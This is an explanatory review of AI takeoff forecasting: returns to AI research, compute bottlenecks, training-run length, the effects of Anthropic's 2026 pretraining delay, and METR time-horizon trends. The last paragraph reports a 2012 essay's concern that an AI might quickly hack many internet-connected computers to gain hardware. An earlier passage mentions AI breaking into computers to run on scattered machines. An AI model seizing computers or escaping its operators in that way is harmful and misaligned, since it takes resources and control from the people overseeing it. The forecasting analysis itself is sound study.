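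Choosing better ideas has no such obvious limit. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If they were assuming a fixed supply of compute, that is already above the ceiling for ρ = −0.5. AIs doing research could also eventually be much better than the best humans. Estimates from manufacturing would miss this effect because they count workers without measuring whether those workers become smarter or faster. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best employees may do so well partly because they get more compute than their colleagues.

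Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. These judgements are untested and come from conversations with human AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as optimising every part of the training system.

Some improvements need few or no large experiments. Programmers can speed up the code that runs on each chip and check the result within minutes. They can also write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of long tasks. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, has found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Forethought argues that only one route to much better AI has to work, so a shortage of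 compute would have to block every route to prevent it.

The easiest improvements to test often have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its peak rate, it can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. The other process then limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

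In principle, researchers could replace an experiment by working through the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But AIs doing the research also run on chips, so this would take far more compute than running the experiment.

Taking the replies together, Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. A fixed supply of compute would then do little to slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion, but could slow the later stages a great deal. Its note gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. The range for ρ seems reasonable for the early stages, since in the table σ hardly matters until labour has grown a lot. The effect on the later stages depends on whether experiments can stay small while models improve, and there is little evidence about that.

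### How long training runs take

A developer with plenty of chips would still have to wait for training runs to finish. These can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who list this delay separately from a shortage of compute. A model learns in successive rounds, each building on the last, so doubling the number of chips doesn't always halve the training time.

If every new model needed a three-month run, a developer could produce at most four generations a year, one after another. But a developer would probably choose shorter runs as software progress sped up, because a run that starts today can't easily take advantage of next month's methods. Suppose software efficiency grows at a proportional rate g and a run lasts for time T. To have a model ready on a given date, the developer has to start T earlier, with less efficient software. The run's effective compute is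 therefore proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is highest when T = 1/g. At tenfold progress a year, g is 2.3 and the best length is about five months. If progress were ten times as fast, the best length would be 16 days. A run that short would use only a tenth of the compute, but software improving at that pace would make up the loss in about five weeks.

Long training runs therefore make a fast takeoff less efficient, but they don't force each generation to take at least three months. The calculation assumes that developers can shorten a run without other losses and can use new methods as soon as somebody finds them. Developers can also keep improving one model through repeated post-training, as Chan and colleagues suggest, though nobody knows how much this can improve it.

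### Why a six-week delay might cost only two or three days

Anthropic gave forecasters a real delay to analyse in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that it would last at least six weeks and was mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

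The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) adds that the true delay is probably slightly longer.

The number is so small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and data, with help from the company's existing models, while the pretraining run waits. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that the next run can use immediately. At tenfold progress a year, software becomes about 30% more efficient in six weeks. A run started in January would therefore produce a better model than the same run started in November.

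What the company loses is six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose research goes a fraction s faster with the new model than with the old one. A delay of 42 days then sets research back by

42 × s/(1 + s) days

which is two to three days if s is between 5% and 8%. This is a simplified calculation and not the AI Futures Project's own, but it shows what such a small estimate requires. The next model must add only a little to the speed of research, or the existing models must be able to catch up with it through further post-training. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would cost 14 days.

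The calculation also assumes that the new methods work as well in the large run as in small experiments. If researchers could discover the next improvements only by doing the large run, they would learn little while they waited and could lose nearly the full six weeks.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can greatly affect Anthropic's position in that race but have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

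Delays that apply to one model after another have larger effects, because the lost research time adds up. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

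The same group estimates that cutting research compute would have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers spend no more than 15% of their compute on making models more capable. In their example, a developer currently spends 64%, so the cap would cut that compute by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would last far longer than six weeks, and it would take away compute that Anthropic can still use for experiments while its pretraining run is on hold.

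## Could software progress keep accelerating without new hardware?

Software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software. Most published estimates put the gain at slightly more than a doubling. But these estimates come from years when hardware was growing quickly, and correcting for that growth can bring them below a doubling.

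### The feedback loop

Once AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of a developer with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Improvements get harder to find, and the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes 75% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If the number of papers triples each time, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

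The standard growth equation expresses the same idea:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency.
- E is research effort, or the number of researchers.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- δ is a constant.

With fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

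growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so progress accelerates if r > 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With no loss from parallel work, λ is 1 and β is 1/r. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes 30 days.

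| Growth in efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 64-fold | 109 | 180 | 290 |
| 1,000-fold | 131 | 300 | 738 |
| 1 million-fold | 144 | 600 | 4,915 |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 145 days. That can't happen, because even ideal software would need some minimum number of operations to do an expert's work, and a fixed set of chips can do only so many operations a second. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches this limit and to reach zero there. But the limit could be far above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research, so the acceleration might last a long time.

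Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. At r = 0.8, efficiency grows 64-fold in less than ten months, although the next 64-fold gain takes more than two years.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in human research effort. If research effort doubles once while efficiency doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4.

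Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort in language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They separately estimated r from OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In natural logarithms, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 a year and its compute by 1.3, while software efficiency grew by about 1.1. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, which gives an r of 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

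The table compares these results with others, including a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
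| Forethought, March 2025 | Several fields and judgement | | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | The same, with hardware fixed | | 0.5 to 2 |

All but one of the ranges include 1. The exception is the range for language models, and its data is incomplete because papers on language don't include all the research that improved these models. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision. If research effort in neighbouring fields grew at a different rate than in language research, the estimate of r is wrong.

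In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an intelligence explosion requires sustained rapid growth, whereas research usually needs more and more effort to maintain a steady pace. The equation already allows for this through β, and rising difficulty doesn't always prevent acceleration. Chips also became harder to improve, but Forethought estimates that r was about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. It thinks this estimate may be too high.

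Thorstad also argues that huge proportional gains in computing have often brought much smaller gains in intelligence. This objection is harder to answer, because r counts doublings of efficiency, and we don't know how much more intelligent AI would become after ten of them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) accepts that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion" and leave out intelligence. But Ord thinks they may set a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

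### Why growing compute may bias the estimates

Suppose the number of researchers doubles once while software efficiency doubles twice. This suggests that r is 2. But if hardware also grew over the same period, and one of those two efficiency doublings was possible only because of that growth, r would be 1 with hardware fixed.

Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Much past progress fits this pattern, including much of the gain from the Transformer.

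Ho and Whitfill calculate how large the bias could be. They assume that labour and experiment compute combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that compute has two-thirds of the weight. If compute stops growing, only labour can grow, and it has a third of the weight, so r falls to a third of its estimated value. That gives 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, both well below 1.

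This correction would be unnecessary if experiments could stay small as models improved, because the number of experiments would then grow with the number of AI researchers.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, adjusts an estimate for computer vision in several steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
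| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves until 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value of r is close to the starting value only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other adjustments would bring r to about 0.6. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimates about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

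### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

Most of these models treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because no number of first-year students could replace some of the best AI researchers. His model, published in October 2026, instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of inference compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

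If only efficiency improves, human work becomes the bottleneck. With unlimited AI labour, research output can rise to at most

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

times its level without AI, where a is the share of the work that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. At that value, AI that can do half the work can raise output at most 6-fold, and AI that can do 90% can raise it about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks, so research soon runs short of AI labour instead.

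Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns have to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research labour. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research labour by 0.86, both in natural logarithms, so the return is 1.07.

The capability return is

(k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

- h is the growth of time horizons, 1.93 a year, or a doubling every 131 days.
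- s is the share of that growth due to software, 46%.
- k measures how quickly longer time horizons reduce the work left for humans. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

The result is 3.45, far above the threshold. (The rounded inputs here give 3.47.) The return is high partly because human tasks are a severe bottleneck in the model, so automating more of them greatly raises the limit on research.

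Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In 37% only the capability return did, in 7% only the efficiency return did, and in the other 7% neither did. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data is too poor to support such an estimate.

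The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's central rate averages four widely differing estimates. Using only the fall in running costs would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 1.36, and using only improvements that don't depend on the scale of training would lower it to about 0.1. The low figure covers only part of software progress, but it is a reason to doubt that 1.07 would hold with fixed hardware.

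The evidence for the high capability return is limited. Tadepalli estimated k from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Research projects can take months, and AI might automate the longest ones more slowly than this trend implies. If he includes all tasks longer than an hour, k falls to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4.

The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of compute for either could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1. The model also leaves out the full automation of research and AI that chooses research directions better than any human could, both of which would make an explosion more likely.

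### How much AI research is automated now?

AI companies began publishing detailed measurements of how far AI has automated their research and development in 2026. Anthropic's June figure covered only the share of its code that AI writes, which had been a few per cent in January 2025. In September, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright published a broader measure. According to Tadepalli, they sorted the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. The 26% figure for August comes from this measure. Anthropic hasn't published the individual tasks or ratings, so outsiders can't check which kinds of work remain.

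*Research acceleration*, also published in September, reports OpenAI's figure of more than three days of research output per human day. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

How much automation speeds up research depends on more than the share of work automated. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Tadepalli's formula gives a higher limit of about 2.2 because it allows for staff moving to the remaining tasks and for extra AI work partly making up for human work. The real speed-up could be much lower than either figure if people have to check the AI's work.

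The share of code is even harder to interpret, because programming is only part of researchers' work. OpenAI's figure has a different problem, because agents can do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Three extra days of minor analyses advance research less than three days of the work researchers consider most important.

To find out how much AI speeds up progress, we would need to measure the rate of progress, for instance in algorithms. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These reports would allow better estimates of r, which indicates whether a speed-up would keep growing after AI had taken over the research.

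### How large and quick could the acceleration be?

Chan and colleagues estimate that software progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, based on averages of Ho and Whitfill's results (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01).

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If we keep r the same but use Forethought's λ of 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. We therefore need to know both r and λ to work out how quickly progress accelerates.

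This calculation starts from today's pace, but full automation would probably speed up research immediately. Forethought considers a developer that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Its model combines four uncertain quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
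| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour on the pace of progress | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The third quantity is how many times the pace doubles when AI labour doubles. It is lower than λ because experiment compute stays fixed.

From simulations with these ranges, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the total that software and hardware together have recently produced in a year, although the simulations hold hardware fixed.

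The 60% estimate depends more on the immediate speed-up than on the feedback loop. Forethought assumes that software has been doubling every three months and has produced half of recent progress. Three years of total progress then equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. If software progress becomes eight times as fast, a doubling takes about 11 days, and 24 of them take nine months even with no further acceleration. At the middle values, feedback makes the second doubling only about 3% shorter than the first. Ten years of total progress in one year would take 80 doublings, or one every four and a half days on average, which requires a much larger immediate speed-up or strong feedback.

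The evidence for the immediate speed-up is thin. Forethought surveyed five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up for software. Forethought chose a middle value of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have made many of the easy improvements.

The limits of software are even more uncertain. Forethought estimates that a person learns with about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, and guesses that the first AI to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP to train. That would leave room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI learned as efficiently as people. Forethought then adds guesses for further gains from better data and from learning algorithms better than the brain's. If the true limits are much closer, progress could slow within months of the immediate speed-up.

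### Can millions of researchers work at once?

The standard equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains an alternative model that the economist Philip Trammell published in 2026. In this model, the benefit of adding researchers at any moment depends on how good the software already is. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how much research can usefully happen in parallel, as well as on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much software improvements add to research.

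Suppose a developer can usefully employ one million AI researchers. If doubling software efficiency raises that number to two million, the limit grows as fast as the workforce and the feedback loop continues as before. If it raises the number to only 1.1 million, most of the new researchers add nothing, and r would have to be above 7 for progress to accelerate. It is hard to tell from historical data which case is closer to reality, because human research teams have never grown so quickly.

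Ord raises the related problem that each cycle of the feedback loop, from one AI system to an improved successor that does research, takes time. The standard equation assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the eighth doubling takes only six days. If the developer needs at least a week to test each new system and put it to work, the equation no longer describes what happens. A bigger improvement in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out.

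Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this delay shrinks towards zero. Simple models predict such infinite growth, though researchers don't expect it. Growth could still be faster than exponential and bring enormous gains within a few months. For example, if efficiency doubled in the first week and each week's total was the square of the previous one, it would go from 2 times its starting level to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times over the next four weeks. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

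### Chip design and chip production

Forethought also describes two feedback loops that involve hardware. It expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design, and finally chip production. Software research is almost entirely digital, so a developer can use an improvement within days. Chip designers can also do much of their work on computers, but a factory has to make the new chips before developers can use them for AI research. Automating production would also require robots that could build and run factories, equipment and power plants, which could take years.

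The hardware loops could matter even if software alone can't sustain an acceleration. When r is below 1 and hardware is fixed, software progress slows down. If hardware keeps growing at a steady rate, the standard equation predicts that software progress will eventually settle at

software growth rate = hardware growth rate × r / (1 − r)

with both rates in logarithms. Suppose AI does all the research and the developer's hardware triples every year. At r = 0.5, software efficiency also settles at threefold growth a year. At r = 0.8, it settles at 3^4, or 81-fold. If r is only slightly below 1, hardware growth at recent rates could therefore sustain very fast software progress, even before AI had sped up the design or production of chips.

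## In what order, and how far apart, does smooth progress bring the milestones?

If a measure of AI ability grows smoothly, the milestones on it arrive in order of difficulty. The time between two of them depends on how many doublings lie between them and how long each doubling takes. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, AI would go from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month in about 19 months.

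### From a curve to a schedule

Suppose we choose a measure, find its doubling time D, and decide that one milestone needs level L₁ and a harder one needs level L₂. Then

gap = D × log2(L₂/L₁)

This is the formula for the gap between the internet and the supercomputer, with a doubling time in place of a growth rate.

Smooth progress can also speed up or slow down gradually. If the first doubling takes time D and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take D × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q). If the first doubling takes four months, four doublings take 16 months at a steady rate, about 14 with q = 0.9 and about 19 with q = 1.1.

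Choosing the levels is often harder than measuring the growth. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon this requires, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The difference is 1.6 doublings, so at his estimated doubling time of four months, this change of judgement alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

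### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience but no prior knowledge of the particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

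METR then runs each AI several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The formula also gives the task length for any other success rate. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at a doubling time of 131 days, so if AI can do a task 50% of the time today, it should be able to do it 80% of the time about ten months from now.

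METR has published several doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The newer set lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper.

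The pace has also changed gradually. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow very quickly while it is a small part of a developer's budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

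By May, the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from an updated test with longer and more open-ended tasks. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

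### From a day's work to a month's

A working month is about 167 hours. To go from 8-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, AI's time horizon has to grow 20.9-fold, which is 4.4 doublings. The table shows how many months this takes, with and without growth in compute.

| | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 19 | 28 |
| Compute frozen, software continues | 41 | 61 |

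The second row uses Tadepalli's estimate that software produced 46% of the growth. If only that part continues, growth falls to 46% of its former rate and every gap becomes 2.2 times as long (1 / 0.46). Given his range of 31% to 71%, the 41-month gap could be anywhere from 27 to 61 months. These figures all assume that software would improve as quickly without new hardware, which the evidence on scale makes doubtful.

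These are extrapolations, not forecasts. They show what follows if a rate continues, and nothing in the formula tells us whether it will.

The recent results fit the faster rate fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, released about seven months later, had one of roughly 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, although METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks. Two more doublings, at 131 days each, would bring the time horizon to a working month by about June 2027.

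### Why the order is firmer than the dates

An error that affects every measurement in the same way moves the whole schedule but doesn't change the gaps between milestones. For example, when METR (2026) left out publicly available tasks in a March note, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. If the lower figure is right and the growth rate is the same, every later milestone arrives about three months later than the 12-hour figure implies, but the step from a day's work to a month's still takes 19 months.

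ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift dates by about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which changes the 19-month gap by less than two months. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

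The order of the milestones depends on even fewer assumptions than the gaps between them. If the growth rate suddenly halved, every later gap would double, but an AI would still reach 8-hour tasks before 167-hour ones. Only milestones close together might change places. By the formula, 8-hour and 10-hour tasks are six weeks apart, but METR estimates that a fifth of its estimated task lengths are wrong by more than a factor of four. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

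There is also a more basic reason to trust the order of the milestones more than their dates. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI research has no measure on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, the way every degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better it is. We can stretch some parts of such a scale and squeeze others without changing the order of the models, but a trend that was straight on the old scale will curve on the new one, so forecasts that extend a straight line will give different dates on the two scales.

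Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this kind of distortion in METR's data. They let the relation between a task's length and its difficulty for AI take any smooth shape, as long as longer tasks were not easier on average. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Above 30 minutes the relation was close to a straight line, which is reassuring for the step from a day to a month. But most of that step lies beyond the data, which included no tasks longer than 30 hours.

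### Skills that advance separately

A curve of AI progress can show the order of only those milestones that lie on it. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, but much of AI research doesn't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning when a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, for example, because the choice might take months to prove right or wrong.

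A milestone that requires several skills arrives only when AI has the last of them. Suppose AI can do 40-hour programming tasks and one-hour judgement tasks, and a milestone requires 160 hours of the first and 8 hours of the second. If both double every four months, programming reaches the required level in 8 months and judgement in 12. If judgement doubles only once a year, it takes three years, so a very good forecast of programming skill could still get the milestone's date wrong by years. For the same reason, a curve for how well AI breaks into computers isn't enough to predict when an AI will be able to run on scattered machines.

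METR has found exponential growth in other kinds of work too, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A skill whose time horizon starts a hundred times shorter and grows equally fast is 6.6 doublings behind, or 29 months at the faster rate.

The gap between benchmarks and real work may be that large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If time horizons on real work grew at the same rate as METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would be a constant delay of about 22 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations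 from June to October, so the delay would keep getting longer.

A neglected skill can also catch up. Models can usually write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested them without it, measuring the length of a question by how long it would take a person. The length that models could answer correctly half the time had doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. The paper's median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes, according to the rough estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. At the old rate, going from three minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years.

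AI capability and software efficiency can also limit each other. Suppose, in Tadepalli's model, that efficient software provides nine times as much AI labour as there is human labour. Once AI can do 90% of research tasks, learning to do the other 10% adds nothing, because people are already free to do them and the developer has no spare AI labour. Only better efficiency then speeds up the research, so an AI able to do 95% of the tasks would look like a capability milestone without making research faster.

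### Does smooth growth mean a slow takeoff?

*Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes an early argument for a slow takeoff. It assumes smooth growth and imagines that an AI arrives in 2080 that is as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers combined. The AI would then improve AI software as fast as they did. Since they never produced explosive progress, the essay concludes that the AI wouldn't either, at least at first, and that it would take decades to double its own intelligence.

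To put a number on this, the essay pretends that AI research began in 2000 and measures the quality of software in years of research. By 2080, the software has a quality of 80. The AI adds 1 a year, so quality grows by 1/80, or about 1.3%, a year. The essay gives the doubling time as around 58 years. (The exact formula, 80 × ln 2, gives 55.)

The figure follows from the assumption that each year of research improves the software by the same amount. The software is then only twice as good after 80 years of work as it was after 40, and its percentage growth must slow over time. The result also depends on an arbitrary starting date. Counting from 1956, when the field got its name, changes the doubling time to 86 years for the same software.

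By one of the lower estimates, each year of research has made AI software about three times as efficient, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. An AI that matched the whole field would start at roughly that pace, about 90 times as fast as the essay supposes. Whether progress then sped up or slowed down would depend on the returns to research effort.

A defender of the essay could fairly object that hardware and staff were growing during those years, but that growth doesn't justify a doubling time of 58 years. Forethought's estimate with fixed compute was a doubling every 13 months. Even counting only the improvements that don't depend on scale, efficiency doubled every eight years, still seven times as fast as in the essay. A better defence is that efficiency isn't the same as intelligence.

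The essay also gives evidence that software can improve slowly. From 1970 to 2001, improvements in compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, made typical programs 3.3 to 8.1 times as fast, a doubling every 10 to 18 years. The pace therefore depends on the kind of software, and we can't infer it from smooth growth alone.

Hardware plays a surprisingly large part in the essay's version of a slow takeoff. In its model, doubling an AI's hardware doubles its intelligence, so four times the hardware would be worth 116 years of software progress. The essay raises the concern that an AI might quickly hack many of the computers connected to the internet. The slower software improves, the more years of progress an AI would gain by taking over those computers.

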